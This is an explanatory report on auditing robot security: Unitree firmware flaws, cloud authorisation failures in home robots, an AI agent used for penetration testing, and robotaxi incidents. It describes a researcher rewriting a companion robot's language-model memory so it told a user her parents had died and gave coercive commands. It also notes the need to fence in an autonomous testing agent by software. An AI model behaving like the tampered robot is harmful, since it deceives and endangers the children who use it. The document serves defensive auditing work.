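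Unitree asked the researchers to repeat the test on newer firmware, version V1.1.11. The original attack failed because Unitree had hidden the message channels that the attack used. But on the same day, the researchers reached the same vulnerable code by altering ready-made programs stored in the phone app. Unitree had blocked one route to the flaw without fixing it, so a retest that only repeated the original attack would have missed the flaw.

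Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 EDU, the education version of the humanoid, and published his findings on 27 August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to gain root access to the computer that controls walking. One went from the local network through the robot's chatbot service. The other started from Bluetooth and again exploited how the robot handled Wi-Fi details.

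The Bluetooth route required a secret key for the target robot. Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. Encryption also failed to keep strangers out in UniPwn, but there it failed because all robots shared one key.

Laflamme also showed that one infected G1 could infect another, using two robots in one room. His test does not show how an infection would spread through a warehouse with dozens of robots, some switched off or running other firmware. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, extends the finding to any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News is more cautious, noting that the G1 and G1 EDU are separate models and that nobody had confirmed whether other Unitree robots were affected.

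An auditor can sort the findings from all these rounds by path, since the path determines who could use each flaw and who has to fix it.

| Path | Robot | Who could use it | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth set-up, 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Anyone in Bluetooth range | Root access | Unitree announced fixes in September 2025 |
| Bluetooth set-up, 2026 | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Anyone in Bluetooth range with the robot's key | Root access | Cloud correction in July 2026, then firmware 1.5.5.0 |
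| Internal messaging | Go2 V1.1.7 to V1.1.9, and V1.1.11 EDU | Any device on the robot's network | Root access after a button press | V1.1.11 hides the channels, except on the EDU version |
| Internal messaging and chatbot | G1 EDU up to 1.5.2 | Any device on the robot's network | Root access | Owner should ask whether 1.5.5.0 covers it |
| Phone app | Go2 V1.1.7 to V1.1.11 | Someone who can alter the app's stored programs | Root access after a button press | V1.1.13 |
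| Cloud, 2025 | Any G1 on the internet | Anyone on the internet | Takeover of the robot | Owner should ask Unitree for the date of the fix |
| Cloud, 2026 | G1 EDU | Anyone with a Unitree account | Key to someone else's robot | Correction in July 2026 |
| Telemetry | G1 | Unitree, and anyone with access to its servers | Status reports every five minutes | Unitree promised better permission controls |

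### Following each fix to the robot

Unitree's handling of reports improved after UniPwn. Laflamme contacted the company on 29 October 2025 and received a reply the next day. On 19 November, Unitree launched a security response centre, which gives researchers an official way to report flaws. Laflamme called its staff prompt and professional but thought the company needed more of them. Unitree later paid him at least $5,000 for the G1 findings.

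Laflamme gave Unitree a private link to his Go2 report, but in a serious lapse, someone shared it outside the company without his consent. A researcher at a Chinese security laboratory then posted it publicly, apparently by mistake, more than three months before Unitree released V1.1.13. Auditors should agree in advance who may read a report of an unfixed vulnerability and how the maker will store it.

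Unlike a firmware update, the cloud correction of July 2026 protected every robot at once, and owners didn't have to install anything. It also interrupted the demonstrated spread between robots, because Laflamme's method depended on the cloud supplying the keys. But it did not repair the flawed Bluetooth software on the robot. According to The Hacker News, someone who already had the right key material could still use the Bluetooth attack route after the correction. An auditor should therefore ask whether Unitree has replaced any keys it might have given to strangers before July.

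When Laflamme published his findings, The Hacker News could find no confirmed firmware version that fixed either G1 flaw. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He had not retested Unitree's first announced fix for the Go2's app flaw either. For each flaw, the audit report should give separate dates for the maker's announcement, the release, the installation on the audited robot and a successful retest, although only the release date is public for firmware 1.5.5.0.

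Some flaws will stay unfixed because customers want the access they provide. Laflamme expects Unitree to leave the messaging flaw in the Go2's EDU version, which it sells to people who write their own programs for the robot. A university laboratory may reasonably accept this if it keeps the robot on an isolated network, but the robot would be a poor choice for a school open day on the guest Wi-Fi. The auditor should record the flaw, list network isolation as a condition of use, and check that the owner meets it, as with the UR20's Dashboard Server. The buyer also needs to know whether the order form specifies the EDU version, since it and the other version can have similar names and firmware numbers.

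The update process also needs an audit. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes weak protection of the firmware packages for all of Unitree's robots on sale in February 2026. At that time, nobody had published a way to plant an altered update without the owner's knowledge. If someone found one, the usual advice to install the latest firmware would no longer be enough, and owners would need a way to verify that an update came from Unitree.

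Researchers have continued to find flaws in areas where earlier ones were found. In May, Posch's *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (2026) reported that Benn Jordan had run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password, the same method UniPwn used. An auditor would need to establish which firmware the robot was running before concluding that a fix had failed. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. The record names no fixed version. The page suggests installing 1.1.11.5, but this advice comes from an AI-generated analysis, so owners should confirm it with Unitree.

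Many known robot flaws across the industry lack evidence of a fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a public database of robot flaws that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026. Only 127 of its 255 records specific to robots (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, but owners cannot rely on that.

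### Scoring a whole humanoid

Individual findings don't tell a buyer how secure one humanoid is compared with another. Surve and colleagues tried to provide such a measure in their 2025 review. They collected 39 attacks and 35 defences from the literature and sorted them into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, middleware (the messages between programs), decision-making, applications and the social interface. They then calculated a score for each robot in four steps:

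1. severity of an attack = likelihood × impact
2. effect of a defence = its ability to stop that attack × how fully the robot implements it
3. coverage of an attack = 1 − (1 − first effect) × (1 − second effect) × … for all the defences
4. score = sum of (severity × coverage) ÷ sum of severities × 100

The inputs range from 0 to 1. For example, a strong defence has an ability of 0.75. If the robot only half implements it, its effect is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. Adding a second defence with the same effect raises the coverage to 1 − 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.61. A robot's score excludes attacks that cannot apply to it.

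Digit, a humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. The G1 EDU scored 48.9%, and Pepper, SoftBank's social robot, scored 39.9%. The researchers worked from data sheets, official documents and a standard deployment scenario. They did not test the robots, so a documented defence could have raised a robot's score even if it fails in practice.

The formula for coverage assumes that defences work independently, which favours robots with many weak ones. Suppose a robot has ten half-implemented defences, each with a limited ability of 0.25. Each has an effect of only 0.125, but together they give a coverage of 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or 74%, almost the same as one strong, fully implemented defence. If all ten run on the same computer, an intruder with root access might switch them off together, and the true coverage would be close to zero.

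The final score is also an average. A robot with complete protection against nine equally severe attacks and none against a tenth scores 90%, even though an intruder who knows the tenth attack can still take it over.

Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a catastrophic attack with a likelihood of 0.2 the same severity as a minor disruption that is certain to happen. On the researchers' scale, an impact of 1.0 means catastrophic failure with severe safety consequences, and 0.2 means a minor disruption. The researchers had little evidence for their likelihoods, because they knew of no major public attack on a humanoid. Mayoral-Vilches objects that frameworks of this kind categorise threats that remain largely hypothetical, and he argues for hands-on study of real robots.

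His objection has merit, although hands-on studies can contain errors too. In the paper he wrote with Makris and Finisterre, a comparison with the industry average lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, but the paper also reports keys shared across the whole fleet. The paper calls the G1's security the most mature its authors had observed in a commercial robot. This is compatible with a score below 50%, since the rest of the industry may be worse.

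Surve and colleagues tested their scores by running the calculation 1,000 times with inputs that varied randomly by up to 25%. The results moved by only about three or four percentage points. But random errors in so many inputs tend to cancel out, so the test doesn't show how much an error shared by many inputs would change the scores. If the researchers overestimated most of the defences because they trusted the makers' documents, all three scores would be too high. The simulation also doesn't account for a defence that is missing altogether, which is an error of 100%. If every severity were a quarter too low, the scores wouldn't change, because the error would cancel out in the division.

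A robot can also score higher because it has fewer features. Suppose a robot faces four equally severe attacks, three with 80% coverage and one, through the microphone, with 20%. It scores 65%. A similar robot with no microphone scores 80%, although its maker has added no protection. Surve and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the scores to rank robots with different abilities. They recommend the method mainly for finding weak layers within one robot. Choosing Digit over the G1 EDU because of the 30-point difference would go against their advice.

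### Severity scores and physical harm

The CVSS ratings of Unitree's flaws leave out danger to people, which Surve and colleagues include in their impact scale. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10, and its *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* rates the network flaw 8.7. Like the ratings for the UR20 and the Vision 60, neither rating counts any effect beyond the robot itself. Yet Laflamme, whom Paganini quotes, warned that an intruder could disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

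The Bluetooth flaw is rated below the network flaw only because the attack counts as harder to carry out. This ranking could be wrong in a hotel lobby, where a guest can stay within Bluetooth range for hours but cannot exploit the network flaw if the owner has locked down the robot's network.

Scores for single flaws also understate the severity of attacks that combine several. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025) rates the key shared by all the robots as medium severity, with a score of 4.7. The other UniPwn flaw, the unsafe handling of Wi-Fi details, scores 7.3. An owner who fixed only flaws above 7 would leave the shared key in place, and an attacker could use it with the next flaw found in the Bluetooth software. The auditor should grade combined flaws by what an intruder can do after exploiting all of them.

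The October 2026 flaw in the Go2 robot dog scores 9.4, and its rating counts serious effects on other systems. OffSeq reproduces the definitions of those effects, which cover loss of confidential information, loss of control over data, and loss of service, but not injury. The Go2 flaw scores well above the humanoid's Bluetooth flaw, but the scores don't measure which robot could hurt someone more. CVSS 4.0 lets an owner add a safety rating for a particular site, though the published base score leaves it out.

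The term "loss of service" is especially misleading for a humanoid, because it may fall when it loses power. A robot dog on stairs may fall too. A 41 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres releases about 240 joules, while the same robot walking at 1 metre per second carries about 20 joules. An intruder who can only switch the robot off could therefore cause a harder impact than one who steers it into somebody at walking pace.

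The Robotic Hacking Community judged that 81 of its 255 robot records (32%) could seriously affect physical safety. This is the group's own analysis, not a count of injuries. As with the Vision 60, the grade also depends on the site. A G1 hanging from a support harness in a locked laboratory cannot fall on anyone, so its Bluetooth flaw mainly threatens data and equipment. If the owner takes the same robot to a trade fair and lets children shake its hand, the flaw needs a retested fix before the fair opens.

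## Home robots controlled through the maker's cloud

A robot vacuum usually receives commands from its maker's servers, so someone who finds a flaw there may reach thousands of homes remotely, whereas an intruder has to be near a G1 to attack it over Bluetooth. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. In 2026, researchers reported serious flaws in the cloud systems of three home robot makers: DJI, SharkNinja and Energize Lab.

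### Proving identity and checking permission

When an owner taps "clean" in a robot vacuum's app, the request goes to the maker's cloud, which passes it to the vacuum. The vacuum proves its identity to the cloud with a stored credential, such as a digital certificate. The cloud should then check what that vacuum is allowed to do. Each machine should have its own private "inbox", according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026).

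A researcher known as tokay0 took a Shark vacuum apart and extracted its certificate. SharkNinja's cloud accepted this certificate for messages to and from any Shark vacuum in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. He used it to run commands as root on a second vacuum of a different model. An intruder could have obtained the owner's Wi-Fi password, the map of the home and, on some models, live video.

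In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth, a penetration tester at the security company Finite State, calls this a failure of authorisation. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation determines what they may do. Shark's authentication worked, since the certificate was genuine, but the cloud didn't restrict the certificate to the vacuum it came from.

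DJI made much the same mistake. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. According to Fortune (2026), the token for his own vacuum gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could access their cameras and microphones and compile floor plans.

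DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. Azdoufal replied, in Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, that encryption protects the connection but not the data inside it. Encryption cannot help when the server sends video to the wrong customer. Unitree's cloud similarly gave robots' keys to any account holder without checking whether the robots were theirs.

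### Machines seen, reachable and misused

Tokay0 watched one Amazon cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. The devices with 673,816 of those numbers (44%) replied to a probe in a way that suggested they supported remote commands. He took control only of vacuums he had bought. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

He saw about 1.5 million machines, could probably have reached 673,816, and proved he could control a handful. CyberInsider reasonably describes the 673,816 as apparently vulnerable, but a vacuum might answer a probe and still reject a harmful command. The number of vulnerable machines could also be higher, because he watched only one region for one day.

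The absence of known misuse is limited evidence that none occurred, because a command sent with a genuine certificate can look like ordinary traffic. An auditor should ask whether the maker's logs record which credential sent each command and which robot received it. With such logs, SharkNinja could search for any vacuum whose credential had been used to send commands to thousands of others. Whether misuse has occurred also matters because European law requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

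DJI's figure is closer to a count of the machines Azdoufal could reach, since the servers treated him as their owner, and it does not show how many homes he looked into.

Azdoufal later examined Eiliko, a talking companion robot from Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), retelling an investigation by The Verge, reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the whole active fleet. The data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. A Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

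Azdoufal then altered the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. Azdoufal said an attacker could change the entire fleet at once. That is plausible, but he demonstrated the changes on only one robot, and trying them on the others would have been indefensible.

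Even after being altered, Eiliko still warned against getting into a stranger's car. An auditor who tested only questions like this might conclude that the protections worked. Because a talking toy can harm a child through speech alone, the tests need to cover a robot with a corrupted memory as well as one with factory settings.

### Checking a correction on the server

Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives the dates of the Shark case. Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. In July the company promised to give a completion date by the 10th but did not. He made the flaw public on 13 July, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July, 141 days after his report but only seven days after publication.

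As with Unitree's cloud correction, owners had nothing to install, but they also had no new version number to check. CyberInsider reports that a Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter cloud permissions, which suggests that SharkNinja introduced the error later, when it changed how it set up devices. Another change could bring the error back, so a retest that finds it fixed in July doesn't show that it is still fixed in December.

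A maker may also announce a fix before it is complete. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw the week before. About thirty minutes later, Azdoufal showed thousands of vacuums still reporting to him, including the journalist's review unit. DJI issued patches on 8 and 10 February. According to TechSpot, the company said the fix had not yet reached every part of its system. Azdoufal said other flaws remained, including a way to bypass the camera's PIN.

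Energize Lab would not answer questions about the Eiliko findings. Parents should keep the toy offline until the company confirms a fix and someone outside the company has checked it.

### One auditor, two robots

Shuttleworth advises reviewers to verify that each device has a unique identity that gives access only to that device's own resources. Auditors usually test this by buying two robots, registering them to separate accounts, and seeing whether one can reach the other. The auditor owns both robots, so no stranger's camera is involved, but the maker should still agree to the tests on its servers.

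| From | Attempt on robot B | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | View the status, map and camera | The cloud refuses |
| Account A | Play a sound or start cleaning | The cloud refuses |
| Robot A's credential | Read B's messages | The cloud refuses |
| Robot A's credential | Send B a harmless command | The cloud refuses |
| B's former account, after a transfer to a new owner | View the camera | The cloud refuses |
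| B's current account | Each of the owner's normal actions above | The action works |

The last row is a control. If the camera doesn't open for the real owner either, the refusals may only mean that the service was down.

Testing only through the app would probably have missed the Shark flaw, because the excessive permissions belonged to the vacuum's certificate. The auditor should also test different models, because two identical new vacuums may share a correct policy while an older model has a faulty one. One model may be able to access another but not the reverse, so five models need 5 × 4 = 20 tests, plus a test between two units of each model. The auditor should repeat these tests in each cloud region the maker uses.

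The auditor should also read the permission rules themselves, since one overly broad rule may cover a function that nobody thought to try.

### Updates, staff access and stored data

The maker's update server is designed to reach every robot in the fleet. A robot should install only software that carries the maker's digital signature, which lets it detect a forged or altered file. The auditor can test this by sending a harmless altered update to a robot they own and checking that the robot rejects it. Signatures don't help if an intruder takes over the system that signs the updates, so the maker should also require two people to approve each release and send it to a few robots first. For a fleet of 68,000, a first batch of 1% would limit a bad update to 680 robots.

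Staff often need access to diagnose faults, but few need to see inside a home. The auditor should find out how many employees can open a camera or send a command, whether the owner has to approve each session, and whether the owner can see a record of it afterwards. Azdoufal typed "suicide" into Energize Lab's database and retrieved passages from users asking about death. An employee with the same search box could run the same search.

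Energize Lab also stored photographs of children and short recordings at publicly accessible web addresses. To test for this, the auditor takes a picture with their own robot, logs out and tries to open the file's address, then deletes the picture and tries again. Shuttleworth advises makers not to store or upload information the device doesn't need. A thief could still get the map from a vacuum that stores it only on board, but a cloud error wouldn't expose it along with other users' maps.

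### When the cloud fails

A home robot may lose its internet connection, or the maker's service may fail while the home Wi-Fi still works. The maker may also close the service permanently. While the robot is working, the auditor can simulate a lost connection by unplugging the router and a service failure by blocking the maker's servers. In both tests, the physical stop button should still work, and the robot should either finish its task safely or return to its dock.

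An audit should also test whether the robot discards expired commands when it reconnects, as a robot dog should after a lost link. Amazon's service stores a state for each device, which can include commands. If an owner taps "clean" during an outage and the command is still stored when the connection returns, the vacuum could start an hour late, while a baby is playing on the floor.

The maker may also be able to switch off an owner's robot. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises an engineer's account of a vacuum that its maker disabled remotely after the engineer blocked its telemetry. The engineer later got it working offline. This is a second-hand report of one owner's experience, but the claim is easy to test by blocking only the telemetry for a few weeks and checking whether the vacuum still cleans.

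### An AI agent tests three home robots

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published a study in which an AI agent called CAI examined a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. The researchers gave it only each product's name. The agent looked for network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses and tried to confirm what it found. A person supervised the tests and intervened for safety reasons when they extended to the makers' cloud systems.

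The study lists 38 flaws, and its authors graded 30 of them as high or critical.

| Robot | Flaws | Main effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | A login shared by the whole fleet gave access to 267 connected mowers | The team confirmed that it could send commands to the fleet |
| Hypershell X exoskeleton | 12 | Anyone in Bluetooth range could send commands, including to the motors | Two flaws come only from reading the app's code |
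| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Someone in Bluetooth range could turn off the suction that holds it to the glass | The team tested motor commands; the fall is an inference |

The mower failed the first half of Shuttleworth's check because its login was not unique. It also had its own mobile data connection, so disconnecting it from the Wi-Fi would not have taken it offline. The mower sent its location every 30 seconds without encryption and stored 456 megabytes of 3D maps of the property.

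Login details left in the exoskeleton's app opened an estimated 3,300 internal support emails, some containing recovery codes for the company's payment and shop accounts, so a flaw in the app could lead to staff access. The team also suspected, but did not confirm, that a programming error could reverse a motor setting, which might throw the wearer off balance. An auditor of the window cleaner should check that a safety rope holds the robot if the suction stops for any reason.

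The abstract describes the discovery as automated and says it would once have taken months of specialised research. In the paper's own comparison, however, an independent human-led team examined the exoskeleton in about five hours and obtained similar results. The paper reports that CAI was three to five times faster than experts, so its time for the same job would be between one hour and one hour and 40 minutes. The paper says its times are approximate and not controlled measurements.

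The saving is therefore mostly in skilled labour. Alias Robotics put the cost of its seven-minute check of a factory arm at 0.5 euros, but these assessments took longer and needed a supervisor, whose pay probably exceeded the bill for the AI. Most of the paper's authors work for or with Alias Robotics, which has the same commercial interest here as in that check, and the paper concludes that robots need AI-based defences. The confirmed flaws are still credible because they involve missing logins and shared passwords, which another tester could check. The claims about speed and the best remedy need independent evidence.

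### What cheap testing changes

Azdoufal's case is better evidence that AI has lowered the skill needed to find security flaws, since he had no security product to promote and was only trying to drive his vacuum with a game controller. SharkNinja's 141 days would be a long time to leave a flaw open if an intruder could find it in an afternoon with an AI agent.

Cloud permissions can change without any change to the robot, so a script should repeat the two-robot test after every server release. Letting an AI agent explore freely is riskier, because if it finds a flaw that affects the whole fleet, its next command may go to a stranger's mower. The auditor should use a separate program to block requests to any serial number except those of the two test robots, rather than rely on instructions to the agent.

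The maker also has to confirm each reported flaw, repair it and check that the repair hasn't disturbed anything else, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026 and that half of those found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. Cheap testing may therefore help attackers more than owners when the maker is a small company that cannot keep up with the reports.

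### What a database of flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community's database gives a rough idea of which routes published attacks use. Its 1,134 assessed flaws include some in drones and AI software. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could exploit 897 of them (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Of the 255 robot-specific flaws, an attacker could exploit 167 (65%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. The database has confirmed fixes for only 127 of the 255.

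The group says on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, that the researchers behind VicOne LAB R7 organise it. VicOne is a security company whose business includes protecting robots. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", which overstates its independence, since VicOne's own researchers run it. The figures could still be correct, but an auditor who relies on them should check how the group classified a sample of the records.

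The percentages describe published flaws, so they don't measure the chance that a particular robot is vulnerable or that someone will attack it. As with Unitree, they depend partly on which robots researchers can afford. A single project can also shift the totals. The 38 flaws that CAI found would equal 15% of the robot-specific records.

Counting flaws also ignores how many machines each one affects. A flaw affecting 267 mowers and one affecting 674,000 vacuums would each be one record. The Shark vacuum flaw, the larger of the two, might not appear in a list built from official flaw numbers, since it had none when tokay0 published it and SharkNinja questioned whether it needed one. Fixes on a server are easy to miss because they leave no new firmware for outsiders to examine, so some of the 128 robot records without a confirmed fix may be out of date.

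## Driverless cars and their remote assistants

Driverless taxis also depend on a connection to their operator's staff, and that arrangement can fail in ways that a penetration test would miss, because no intruder is involved. On 2 October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street when it moved, without waiting for staff, to what its software treated as a safer place to stop. In December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, waited too long at dark traffic lights in the same city for staff to respond.

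### How pulling over became the hazard

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human-driven Nissan hit her there, threw her into the Cruise car's path and drove away. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

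| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane while the car is still about 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
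| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres (20 feet) further on |

After a collision of this kind, the car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there if the impact was frontal, but to move to the outermost lane if it was from the side. The software classified the impact using the positions it had tracked just before contact. By then the lidar was detecting only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car.

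The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But the map mislabeled the lane's edge, and the software rejected the spot. If the car had identified the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. In STPA's terms, the controller provided an action that caused the hazard. The car was trying to reach a safe state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible.

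Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Exponent concluded more cautiously that the car might not have avoided it even by reacting to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, because the Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before that point. Koopman's view that the car had time to stop seems better supported, although Exponent also argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her.

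There is less dispute about the second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends waiting for remote staff to confirm that the car can move, and suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that doesn't wait. On a street with a 25 mph limit, blocking traffic for half a minute does little harm by comparison. The choice is harder on a freeway, where a stationary car may cause another crash, so an auditor should ask for a separate justification of the car's behavior there.

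### What Cruise knew and what it reported

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. According to an employee's notes from later interviews, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant. Koopman infers that the team knew of the dragging almost at once, but the notes don't show that anyone realised the pedestrian was under the moving car. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never settled exactly what the assistants saw.

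A bystander called the emergency services, and nothing in the investigation indicates that Cruise did. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classed it as minor, and it took about two hours to raise it to the most serious grade. Meanwhile, a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel. He believed this was to protect the pedestrian's privacy.

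The full video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28, after it had processed all the car's other data. By 3:45, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this to a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people knew before the company met regulators that day. Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

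In the meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise told them about it. The city's police, fire and transport agencies saw the whole video and discussed it, which is some evidence that the company wasn't hiding the dragging from everyone. But Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior staff knew otherwise.

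The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires crash reports to describe events before, during and after a crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise sent it the full video on 3 October but left the dragging out of both the one-day and ten-day reports. Connection problems cannot explain these omissions, because the reports were written. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

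Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Smith (2024), a law scholar, noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors and that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Ten months after the report, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. An auditor should therefore treat an investigation that a company commissions into its own honesty as first-party evidence, even if the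 investigators read many documents.

Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions and said it was "profoundly remorseful". It updated its software and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. NHTSA required regular reports on software updates, traffic violations and the benchmarks Cruise used to judge its safety. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

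### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected 130,000 customers in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller power outages. During a larger outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

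Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This is evidence that most of the fleet's decisions needed little help. But the company doesn't say how many requests for help the cars made, how long they waited or how many stalled, so an outsider can't tell whether the backlog was ten cars or several hundred.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. The average number of assistants occupied is:

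busy assistants = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and each request takes 30 seconds. These figures are illustrative, not Waymo's. The requests would keep about 4 assistants busy if each car asked for help once an hour, and about 42 if each asked ten times an hour. These staffing numbers don't allow for breaks or for requests that arrive in bunches.

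Suppose the company has six assistants on duty, which is comfortable for an ordinary day. Together they can answer 720 requests an hour. When an outage raises the rate to ten requests per hour of driving, 72 moving cars keep all six assistants busy. The other 428 cars are stopped, either waiting for help or receiving it, and each request takes about 36 minutes to clear. More than half the fleet would be standing still within six minutes. Doubling the staff to 12 would still leave 356 cars stuck.

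Hiring enough assistants for the worst hour of the year is expensive, and Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send them. It began giving the cars information about regional power outages so that they could "more decisively" cross intersections where the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained.

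Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but each check that Waymo removes may have been catching mistakes. An auditor should ask for the staff's past answers to those checks. If staff had corrected the car's plan once in every 1,000 checks, removing the check at 7,000 dark signals would let through about seven mistakes. The auditor would then need to know how serious those mistakes were, for example whether the car started hesitantly or pulled out in front of a bus.

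Adding staff or reducing requests may also not be enough once the street is blocked. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. An assistant who sees one car's request at a time may not know which cars to prioritise. Koopman told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could disable mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and adding assistants would then hardly help.

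### Stoppages and recalls in 2026

Waymo stopped its Bay Area service again on 18 November 2026, this time because of floods. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause. Reducing the fleet in advance limits how many cars can get stuck, but it works only for emergencies that someone can forecast.

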